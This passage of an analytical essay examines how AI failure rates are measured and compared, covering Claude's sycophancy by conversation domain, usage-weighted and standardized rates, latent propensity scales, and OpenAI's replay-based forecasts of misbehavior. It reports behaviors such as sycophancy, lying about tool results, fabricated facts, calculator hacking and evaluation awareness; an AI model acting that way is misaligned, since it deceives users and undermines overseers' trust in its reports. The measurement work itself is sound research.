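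Conversation length may matter more. According to ThePrint, relationship conversations average 22 turns, while parenting conversations average under 7. If each turn carried the same independent chance of a sycophantic reply, a rate of 25% over 22 turns would mean about 1.3% per turn, and a 7-turn conversation with the same risk per turn would have a rate of about 9%. Real turns are not independent, but much of the relationship domain's high rate could come from counting whole conversations, since longer ones give the model more chances to give a sycophantic reply.

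### Ranking problems by count or by rate

Anthropic chose to work on relationships, the domain with the most sycophantic conversations, rather than spirituality, which had the highest rate of sycophancy. Its researchers identified the ways people pressured Claude, such as criticizing its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship conversations around them for training.

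The argument for ranking by count is that it directs effort to where the most people are affected. Halving the rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations would prevent about 565 sycophantic conversations in a sample of this size, compared with about 285 for spirituality. The overall rate would fall from 9% to 7.5% in the first case and to 8.2% in the second. Spirituality would be the better target only if a sycophantic conversation there did at least twice as much harm, or if the problem were at least twice as easy to fix.

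A small rate can still amount to many conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 risky conversations a day, which is not a count of people harmed. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because people seldom return to report the consequences.

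The argument for ranking by rate is that it reflects the risk to each user. Someone who asks Claude for spiritual guidance has a 38% chance of a sycophantic conversation, however few other people ask for it. If a developer always ranks by count, problems that affect small groups may never reach the top of the list, however badly the model treats those groups.

Conditional rates are also more useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters, which is safe, and 8 meters, which is dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 meters over the whole crossing. A walker who can't tolerate more than 6 meters should refuse to cross, even though the 5-meter average looks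 safe. A walker who can see where the long spans are can use only the short ones. Published conditional rates would help users in the same way, by showing them which kinds of question to take elsewhere.

Rates can also be compared with a limit set for each use. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests that depends on the use's risk class. A system that decides on credit applications would get a much tighter budget than an internal search assistant running on the same model. The most urgent problem is then the one furthest over its budget, which may be neither the most common nor the one with the highest rate. If the limits were 5% for relationship advice and 20% for spiritual guidance, the rate for relationships would be five times its limit and the rate for spirituality about twice its limit.

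A looser limit on sycophancy is defensible for some conversations about spirituality. According to ThePrint, some of the sycophancy there is Claude playing a fortune teller and giving users the tarot or astrological predictions they would like to hear. Some people who ask for a tarot reading want entertainment, while others will make decisions based on the answer. If a grader marks both kinds of conversation as sycophantic, the rate will be high but won't show how much of the sycophancy is harmful.

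Weighting by severity could change the order again. ThePrint reports that the study rated 81% of health and wellness conversations as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes. Health made up 27% of guidance. If its sycophancy rate matched the average of about 5% outside relationships and spirituality, there would be about 540 sycophantic health conversations, about 440 of them high-stakes. Relationships would still have more sycophantic conversations in total, but could have fewer high-stakes ones.

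On the published figures, Anthropic's choice was reasonable, since a twofold difference in count is hard to outweigh without evidence about severity. To test its newer models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and graded the results. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the rate fell in other domains too, so the training may also have helped there. But many things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. Because the test conversations were chosen for earlier sycophancy, the results also don't show that the 25% rate in ordinary use has halved.

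Ranking by count is also sensitive to small errors in the rates of very common uses. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was under 1%. If relationships and lifestyle made up 5% of use, they would account for 400 cases per 100,000 conversations. Software would account for 360 if its rate were 0.9%, but only 40 if its rate were 0.1%. A grading error of less than one percentage point could therefore determine whether software appears to be a minor source of the problem or one of the largest.

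### Combining test results with usage shares

A new model has no usage of its own to measure, but a developer can test it on prompts of each type and weight the results by the shares observed in use. If $t_k$ is the failure rate on test prompts of type $k$, the estimate and its error are

$$\hat R = \sum_k w_k\, t_k, \qquad \hat R - R = \sum_k w_k\,(t_k - r_k)$$

This avoids the need for a huge sample of real conversations, since testers can write 500 prompts for a type that would hardly ever appear in an ordinary sample. Besides the right mix of types, the method requires $t_k$ to be close to $r_k$, so the test prompts of each type must be about as difficult for the model as the real ones.

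Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, apply the method to models from 2024. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to pass-or-fail rates. They estimate exposure from such rates by multiplying the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of similar requests in WildChat. The table shows their figures for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

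| Category | Not refused in the test | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated cases per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | about 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | about 1,150 |

The test failure rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of about 9, while the estimated numbers of cases differ by a factor of about 1,000. Most of the difference in the number of cases comes from how often people make each kind of request.

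Yu and colleagues say that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same share. The ranking can change when several categories are added together. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus fails less often than Meta's Llama 3 8B, at 14.9% against 17.1%. Weighted by WildChat shares, Opus fails more often, with about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries against 1,370, because it refuses fewer requests for sexual content.

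The researchers describe these as rough estimates because WildChat is not a representative sample of use. The test prompts and the real queries may also differ. A benchmark prompt about self-harm is a request the model should refuse, but a real message about self-harm may come from someone looking for support, and a refusal could be the wrong reply. Multiplying the two figures treats these situations as the same.

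*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chats. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. The paper concludes that a clean benchmark result cannot support conclusions about deployment without a further assumption linking the two.

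That comparison is weaker evidence about the recombination method than it appears. Most real queries are unrelated to harm, so harmful test prompts would look unlike them even if they perfectly matched the few real requests for harmful material. The paper notes that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks. A proper check would compare test prompts with real ones in the same category.

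*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 500 conversations written to provoke sycophancy. The models failed in 56% of conversations about intimate relationships, 56% of those about work and careers, and 40% of those about health, finance and law. Weighting these rates by each domain's share of conversations in Anthropic's study gives a rough estimate of about 48% sycophancy across the study's four largest domains, over five times the 9% that Anthropic measured across all guidance conversations.

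The high estimate is unsurprising, since the test conversations were harder and the models and graders were different. The bigger problem is that the recombined rates put the domains in the wrong order, and a developer who relied on them would have trained on the wrong one. Careers made up 26% of real guidance conversations and relationships 12%, so the recombined rates imply that careers would supply more than twice as many sycophantic conversations as relationships. But Anthropic found that relationships supplied the most, which means the career rate in its data must be below about 12%, less than half the relationship rate.

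*FIGS* could still be a good test. Its career conversations may contain pressure that real ones usually lack, but it may correctly measure how models behave under that pressure. If every test rate were too high by the same factor, the recombined estimate would still put the domains in the right order. The order can go wrong when the test exaggerates some domains more than others. A developer can check for this by running an older model on the same test and comparing its rate in each domain with the rate already measured in real use.

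Risk depends on how much harm failures cause as well as how often they happen. Yu and colleagues extend their method to harm by estimating the copyright liability of a service with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply the number of queries by the chance of a copyright-related attempt to get around the safeguards, the chance that the model complies, the chance of legal action, and the typical award. The result is about $10,000 a year. They had no figure for copyright-related attempts, so they used the share of queries that try to get around the safeguards for any purpose, about 1%. Replacing the typical award with the low and high values they give, about $345 and $2.9 million, changes the result to about $100 and $1 million a year. They present the calculation to illustrate the structure of such an estimate, but it also shows that uncertainty about severity can be far larger than uncertainty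 about the failure rate.

### How the choice of categories hides problems

Merging the invented crisis conversations with everyday ones hid their high failure rate, and the same can happen with real categories.

If Anthropic had put spirituality under health and wellness, the merged domain would have had 31% of the conversations and a sycophancy rate of about 9%, the same as the average for all guidance. This again assumes a rate of about 5% for health conversations. The merger would have hidden spirituality's high rate without changing Claude's replies or the overall rate.

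The results also depend on how conversations are assigned to domains. Anthropic put each conversation that touched on several domains under its most prominent topic. A tarot reading about a former partner could reasonably count as spirituality or as relationships. If many such readings moved from one domain to the other, the rates and counts of both would change, and so might the ranking of domains.

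Some problems cut across conversation topics. Sharma and colleagues also rated how vulnerable users were, for example whether they showed signs of an acute crisis, and how much they relied on the model. Rates of disempowerment potential rose steadily with both. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. A table of rates by topic would spread these conversations across health, relationships, work and other subjects, where the much larger number of ordinary conversations would dilute their effect on each rate.

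*FIGS* labels some of its test scenarios as low, medium or high severity, but the labels barely predicted how often models failed. Failure rates by domain ranged from 30% for science and technology to 57% for family and friends, and *FIGS* recommends breaking down results by domain. Severity labels are still useful for deciding how much a failure matters.

Splitting categories further can reveal differences, but it makes each estimate less precise. With about 4,500 relationship conversations, the 25% rate has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points either way at the 95% level. If Anthropic divided these conversations into 50 groups of about 90, the error in each group would be about 9 points. Two or three groups would probably show rates above 33% by chance even if all 50 had the same true rate. A developer who finds an alarming rate in a small group should therefore measure it again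 on a fresh sample from that group before deciding that it needs a fix.

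## Whether a usage-weighted rate describes the model or its users

A usage-weighted rate can change while the model stays the same. If the developer in the invented example stopped offering its coding agent, its overall rate would fall from 7.85 to about 3.1 failures per 100,000 responses. If it instead doubled its traffic by attracting people who ask only everyday questions, the rate would fall to about 4.4. One objection to usage weighting is that the rate depends on the model's customers as well as the model, so it cannot show what the model is disposed to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues hold a version of this view. They argue that researchers now measure capabilities in ways that don't depend on a benchmark's mix of questions, and should do the same for propensities.

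The case for usage weighting is that a risk estimate should describe the model and its users together, because how much harm a model does depends on the situations people put it in. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know about those situations. Withdrawing the coding agent would prevent more than half of the failures, so the lower rate reflects a safer product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on usage, describing them as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

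The reply works less well for the extra everyday questions. They nearly halve the rate, but they also add failures, with 8.85 now for every 7.85 before. Measuring total harm therefore requires the number of responses as well as the rate. The objection is strongest when someone uses the rate to compare two models, because the models' users may differ too.

### How a better model can have a higher failure rate

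Suppose the developer releases a successor that fails less often in all three context types, while coding agents grow to 10% of responses and everyday questions fall to 89.9%.

| Context type | Old share | Old model's failures per 100,000 | New share | Successor's failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 95% | 1 | 89.9% | 0.8 |
| Coding agents | 4.9% | 100 | 10% | 80 |
| Conversations with people in crisis | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 1,800 |
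| All responses | 100% | 7.85 | 100% | 10.52 |

The overall rate rises by about a third, even though someone who makes the same kinds of request as before now faces a lower risk. The model still fails 100 times as often when it works as a coding agent as when it answers everyday questions, so the growth in coding agents' share of usage outweighs the improvement in the model. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

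To separate the model's effect from the effect of a shift in usage, the developer can calculate the overall rate for each combination of model and usage mix.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 7.85 | 12.90 |
| Successor | 6.48 | 10.52 |

On the old mix, the successor lowers the rate by 1.37, and the change of mix then raises it by 4.04. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives a rise of 5.05 from the mix and a fall of 2.38 from the model. Both calculations add up to the observed rise of 2.67. They divide it differently because an improvement in coding agents prevents more failures when people use coding agents more. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way around this in 1955, which is to average the two calculations. With primes marking the values after the change,

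$$R' - R = \sum_k \frac{w_k + w'_k}{2}\,(r'_k - r_k) \;+\; \sum_k \frac{r_k + r'_k}{2}\,(w'_k - w_k)$$

The model's part of the change comes to −1.87 and the mix's part to +4.54.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the release caused the change in mix. If coding use would have grown anyway, the new model should be compared with the old model on the new mix, and the release prevented 2.38 failures per 100,000 responses. If people started using the coding agent because the new model was better at coding, the release also caused the mix shift, and it raised the rate by 2.67 per 100,000. Even then, overall harm may not have increased, since the new users may have left a rival tool that failed more often.

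The split also depends on how finely the developer divides the context types. Suppose half of the coding work is supervised, with 50 failures per 100,000 responses, and half is unattended, with 150. The overall rate for coding is 100. If unattended work grows to 80% of coding, that rate rises to 130 with no change in the model. A developer with a single coding category would attribute the whole increase to the model.

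Williams and colleagues avoid defining categories by running the same model on two sets of real contexts. They compare how often GPT-5.4 misbehaves in contexts from its own deployment and in contexts from GPT-5.2's, which isolates the effect of the mix of contexts. For the 20 kinds of misbehavior they tracked, the mix changed the rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

They also followed misbehavior rates week by week. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, but for the behaviors that varied most, the change of model made the larger difference. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those deployments, which complicates the comparison. Still, a developer that compares one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the new model.

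### Standardized rates

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. Our World in Data's *How does age standardization make health metrics comparable?* describes the usual solution, which is to adjust each country's rate to a "standard population" with a fixed age structure. Applied to AI models, this *direct standardization* replaces each developer's own shares with a common set, $s_k$:

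$$R_{\text{std}} = \sum_k s_k\, r_k$$

The successor's rate of 6.48 failures per 100,000 responses is directly standardized to the old usage mix, so it is the right figure for judging whether the model improved. But users experienced a rate of 10.52, and a system card that reported only 6.48 would understate their risk by more than a third. The US National Library of Medicine gives a similar warning about age-adjusted rates, which it says are not the actual rates of death or disease in a population.

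Standardized rates matter even more when comparing laboratories with different customers. Suppose a rival sells only to businesses, so that 40% of its responses come from coding agents, 60% answer everyday questions, and none occur in crisis conversations. Its model fails half as often as the original model in both types of use, yet its overall rate is 20.3 per 100,000, against 7.85 for the original. Someone comparing the published rates would choose the original model, even though it fails more often in both types.

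Standardizing the rival to the first developer's mix reverses the order, but it exaggerates the rival's advantage. The rival's rate comes to about 2.9, which is 63% lower than the first developer's, partly because the rival has no crisis conversations and so no failures in them. On the types the two have in common, the rival fails half as often. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) shows how misleading missing categories can be. In its example, one hospital has death rates 20% higher than another's for both adults and elderly patients, but it treats no children. Standardized to the national mix of patients, it appears 20% better. Rescaling the weights for the two groups it treats so that they add up to 1 makes it appear 7% worse, which is still too favorable.

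Real comparisons have many such gaps. Nicholl and colleagues studied 146 English hospitals, and each had no patients in some combinations of diagnosis, age and other characteristics. The researchers propose grouping patients by predicted risk of death. A statistical model fitted to all the hospitals' data predicts each patient's risk. The analyst then sorts patients into about ten risk groups, calculates each hospital's death rate in each group, and combines the rates using the same weights for every hospital. Two hospitals that ranked among the worst eight under conventional direct standardization were not among the worst 40 under this method.

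Laboratories could likewise group contexts by how often models in general fail in them. The business-only laboratory would then probably have responses in most of the groups. But fitting the risk model requires pooling data from all the laboratories, and competitors have little reason to share theirs. Grouping contexts by predicted risk may also hide differences between models, since one model may handle difficult coding tasks well and distressed users badly.

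Small categories make models hard to compare even when no category is empty. In the invented example, the successor's failure rate in crisis conversations is 1.8%, compared with 2% for the old model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 73,000 crisis replies from each model, but a random sample of 100,000 responses contains about 100 crisis replies.

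*Indirect standardization* avoids estimating each developer's rate in every small category. It compares the failures a developer observes with the number expected if a reference failure rate $r^*_k$ applied to its own mix:

$$\text{ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k}{\sum_k w_k\, r^*_k}$$

Each AI laboratory could replay a sample of its own traffic through one shared, publicly available reference model and report its own model's failures as a percentage of the reference model's, without revealing its customer mix. A figure below 100 would mean fewer failures than the reference model.

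The ratios can still be unfair, because each laboratory's own mix supplies the weights. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes two hospitals that provide identical care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with national rates of 6% and 2%. The hospital with 20% urgent patients scores 136, and the one with 80% scores 61. Both do unusually well with urgent patients, so the hospital that admits more of them looks better.

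The distortion was small among the 61 Dutch hospitals that Pouw and colleagues studied. Giving every hospital the average share of urgent patients changed its ratio by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved between the better-than-expected, average and worse-than-expected groups. But these hospitals served fairly similar populations, with urgent patients making up between 38% and 76% of admissions. The users of a consumer chatbot and a coding product differ much more, so the Dutch result is weak evidence that the distortion would be small for AI.

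Direct standardization is therefore the better basis for comparing laboratories, if they all have enough data in the important categories and agree on a standard mix. A model that is better in every category will rank first under any mix, although the size of its lead will vary. But when each model is better in some categories, the choice of mix can decide which ranks first, as it did when Claude 3 Opus beat Llama 3 8B on equal weights but lost on WildChat's. Health statisticians usually use the US census population for American comparisons. AI has no equivalent standard, though Williams and colleagues suggest WildChat for comparisons between companies.

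### Estimating a propensity directly

The alternative from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is to estimate a model's position $\theta$ on a scale such as risk aversion. Each test item has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ between which a model is likely to succeed. The position is *latent*, meaning that researchers infer it from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability of success is

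$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'h)^2}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $h = (b_u - b_l)/2$ is half the width of the range, and $a' = a + e^{1/h} - 1$ sets how steeply success falls away at the limits. The numerator shrinks toward zero when $\theta$ is well below the lower limit or well above the upper one. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 at the middle of the range, and the adjustment to the slope keeps it close to one half at either limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes a standard one for capability tests, in which having more of the trait never hurts.

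For the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, the researchers give a range from −3 (reckless) to +1 (slightly too cautious). With $a = 1$, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 0 does so about 90% of the time, a model at +1 about 54%, and a model at +3 about 4%.

GPT-4.1 assigned the ranges using written descriptions of each level of the scale. Starting from 0, it moved down one level at a time and judged whether a model with that much bias would still choose the unbiased answer more than half the time. It then did the same going up. Software uses these ranges and a model's answers to find the value of $\theta$ that makes the answers most probable.

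Unlike a simple failure rate, $\theta$ hardly changes when testers add easy questions, because a question that models with almost any $\theta$ answer correctly gives almost no information about a particular model's $\theta$.

The researchers tested twelve models on 1,412 multiple-choice items covering the four tendencies listed earlier, including risk aversion and introversion. They ran the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and with prompts asking for seven degrees of bias, from −3 to +3. The correlation between the requested bias and the estimated position was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. The method can therefore usually detect a deliberately introduced bias, though it was much less consistent for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached a correlation of 0.9.

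The formula described the models' ordinary behavior less well. For risk aversion without a system prompt, the measure of fit, which is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0 when the formula explains nothing, was below 0.1 for ten of the twelve models. A low fit is expected for a model with no bias, which would answer nearly everything correctly and leave little to explain, but some of these models had estimated positions well away from zero. GPT-4o's was −1.34, with a fit of −0.03. The researchers also describe OpenAI's o1 as leaning introverted because its estimate was −0.94, but the standard error was 1.96, so the data are consistent with a strong lean in either direction.

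They then tested whether the ranges help predict success on other tasks. For each model, they trained a classifier that used 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires to predict which questions the model would get right. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, adding the propensity ranges to the classifiers raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.693 for models told to be unbiased.

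On six public benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, adding the ranges raised the score by 0.019 on average when the classifier had not been trained on the benchmark, with gains for ten of the twelve models. The gain was negligible when the classifier had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. These results show that the ranges carry some information that holds across tasks. They are weaker evidence for $\theta$ itself, because the classifiers used the questions' ranges and not the models' estimated positions.

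### The 28-propensity battery

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, need for power, conscientiousness and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 items, in settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item offers an answer that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. One example asks an AI anesthesiologist whether to share a patient's heart rate with the AI surgeon or withhold it to stay independent.

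GPT-4o recorded the range it intended for each item, and GPT-5.1 then judged the range without seeing that record. The two matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Exact agreement varied from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. GPT-5.1 tended to extend ranges that should have stopped at 0. Errors in one direction don't cancel out as items are added, and they could shift every model's estimated position.

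Romero and colleagues state that this comparison tests only consistency. Models wrote the items from the scale descriptions and rated them against the same descriptions, so there is no independent evidence that the ranges are right. The battery is also a set of materials for future measurements and hasn't yet produced an estimate of any AI system's propensities.

### Whether latent propensities remove the need for weights

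A developer cannot tell from $\theta$ alone how often a model will fail, because the failure rate also depends on the requests it receives. A model at +1 on the risk-aversion scale fails about 46% of the time on requests with a range from −3 to +1, and never on requests with a range from −1 to +3. If the first kind makes up 10% of a product's requests and the second kind the rest, the failure rate is 4.6%. If they are equally common, the rate is 23%, even though the model's position on the scale is the same.

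Rare failures are even harder to predict. With about 350 items for each propensity, a test cannot directly measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer would have to infer it from the shape of the formula, which sets the probability of failure to zero at the middle of each range, even if a real model sometimes fails there.

The method also doesn't fully separate a model from its customers. A system prompt moved Llama 3.3's estimated position on risk aversion from −2.13 to +2.22. Companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so an estimate made without one describes a situation that many users will never be in. Adding a customer's system prompt makes the estimate describe the model and those instructions together.

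A single $\theta$ also assumes that a model has the same propensity whatever the subject. Claude's rates of sycophancy were 38% in conversations about spirituality and about 5% in most other guidance. The same $\theta$ could produce both figures if it takes less flattery to count as sycophantic in conversations about spirituality. Alternatively, Claude may be more inclined to flatter people on that subject. Researchers could find out by estimating $\theta$ separately for each subject and comparing the results. The battery would allow a similar check, since each propensity's items cover ten different settings, but Romero and colleagues leave the effect of context to future research. If the estimates differ between settings, an overall $\theta$ will depend on how many items the test includes from each one, and researchers will again have to choose a reference distribution.

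## Forecasting a new model's behavior by replaying real conversations

In the invented example, the developer could have calculated the successor's rate of 6.48 failures per 100,000 responses on the old mix before release, but not the 10.52 that users later experienced. Deployment Simulation uses real conversations to estimate a new model's failure rate on the old mix.

The method goes back to *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. Williams and colleagues published the full study in June 2026 and refined the post's list of misaligned behaviors.

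### How a simulation works

The developer samples user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. For each sampled message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the *prefix*, and deletes the rest. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to draft a complaint letter, asks for a firmer tone, and then asks whether it has sent the letter. If the developer samples the third message, the prefix contains all three messages and the deployed model's first two replies. The new model then writes the third reply, and it might claim to have sent the letter even though it cannot send anything.

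Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The developer adds any important ones to its list, writes a grader for each behavior on the list, and freezes the graders' instructions. The forecast for each behavior is the share of replies that its grader flags. After releasing the model, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the results with the forecasts.

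Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the simulated rate of behavior $c$ when model $X$ answers prefixes from the deployment of model $Y$:

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \Pr_{h \sim D_Y,\; a \sim X(h)}\big[\,g_c(h,a) = 1\,\big]$$

Here $D_Y$ is the distribution of prefixes in $Y$'s deployment, $h$ is one prefix, $a$ is $X$'s reply to it, and $g_c$ is the grader's verdict. The arrow points from the model that writes the reply to the model whose users supplied the conversation. For example, $r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it answers GPT-5.2's users. The developer uses this rate to forecast $r_c(5.4)$, the rate in GPT-5.4's own deployment.

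The new model writes only the last reply, after earlier replies from the old model, so the simulation can't show how a person would respond to several replies in a row from the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one turn in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### The test on four releases

The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three deployments and about 700,000 from the GPT-5.4 deployment, all from the filtered ChatGPT traffic described earlier. Of the 20 behaviors, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and 9 are other behaviors, such as lying about the results of a tool. For these nine, the grader also reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

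The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts, filing them and its analysis plan in a public registry before seeing the outcomes. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation, filed a second set on April 20, and first looked at the real rates on April 21. The main analysis uses the second set, which was made after the release. OpenAI's announcement simply calls these forecasts preregistered.

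The team registered three hypotheses. The first two were that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, and better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses.

### Forecasting whether a behavior becomes more common

To forecast whether a behavior would become more or less common, Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rate for the new model with a simulated rate for the old one, so that an error common to both simulations would cancel out. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content behaviors, giving 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation forecast the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Both methods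 missed the rise in sexual content from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which was simulation's only miss.

Simulation forecast better than Challenging Prompts, but part of the gap comes from one behavior, extremism. Every model failed 0.0% of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, and the researchers count a tie as a wrong forecast, which accounts for three of that method's six misses. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, about what chance would give.

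Most of the large changes also come from the retrospective part of the study. Only 4 of the 13 come from GPT-5.4, and the simulated predictions were correct for all four. Williams and colleagues nevertheless present the 12 out of 13, or 92%, as a result of the GPT-5.4 study in their forum announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its summary without mentioning that it applies only to large changes. The figure for all 27 comparisons is 74%.

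### Forecasting the rate itself

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 5 or 20 for a real rate of 10 is off by a factor of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts for the three newer models. The correlation between the forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

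| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

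The method's best forecast was for lying about tools. The real rate tripled, and the simulated rate was within 5% of the new one. For fabricated facts, the most common behavior, the forecast was half the old rate, but the real rate rose by a fifth.

The median error and the correlation are less impressive than they sound, because a forecast of no change does about as well on both. Based on the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the median error is about 1.5 both for simulation and for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate strongly with the real rates.

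The preregistered comparison gave the same answer. Its score is the average surprise of the observed outcome under the forecast. If graders flag $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[\,K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Simulation scored better (lower) than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but worse on average. The researchers used a sign-flip test, which tries every combination of positive and negative signs for the 20 differences in score and records how often the average favors simulation at least as much as the actual average did. This happened in 66% of combinations ($p = 0.66$), so the test does not support the claim that simulation beats assuming no change.

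Common behaviors have the most influence on this score. Simulation was wrong by a factor of 2.5 about fabricated facts and by a factor of 21 about calculator hacking, yet the fabricated facts hurt its score more. Simulation would have come out ahead on average without fabricated facts, but this isn't a good reason to discount the result, because it would have lost by much more without its success on lying about tools. The comparison is also sensitive to single numbers. The April filing listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the assumption of no change look worse. With that error, the p-value was 0.20.

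Williams and colleagues explain the result by noting that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. Where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change for 8 of 11 behaviors, compared with only 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. This split is of limited help to a developer, because nobody knows before a release which behaviors will change. It also favors simulation, since assuming no change is bound to do badly on the behaviors that changed most.

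Still, developers want forecasts mainly to warn them of changes, which an assumption of no change can never do. The table suggests that simulation gives such warnings but that some are false. A developer who compared GPT-5.4's forecasts with GPT-5.2's real rates would have had good reason to worry about lying about tools, but would also have wrongly expected half as many fabricated facts.

### Converting test scores into rates

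The rival forecasts come from Challenging Prompts. To convert a failure rate on these prompts into a rate in ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line. For each behavior, let $x$ be a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts and $q$ its rate in real use. They assumed

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

and chose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the formula. Taking logarithms makes this a statement about ratios: if $\alpha = 1$, halving the test rate halves the real rate. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the real rate would fall by only about 30%.

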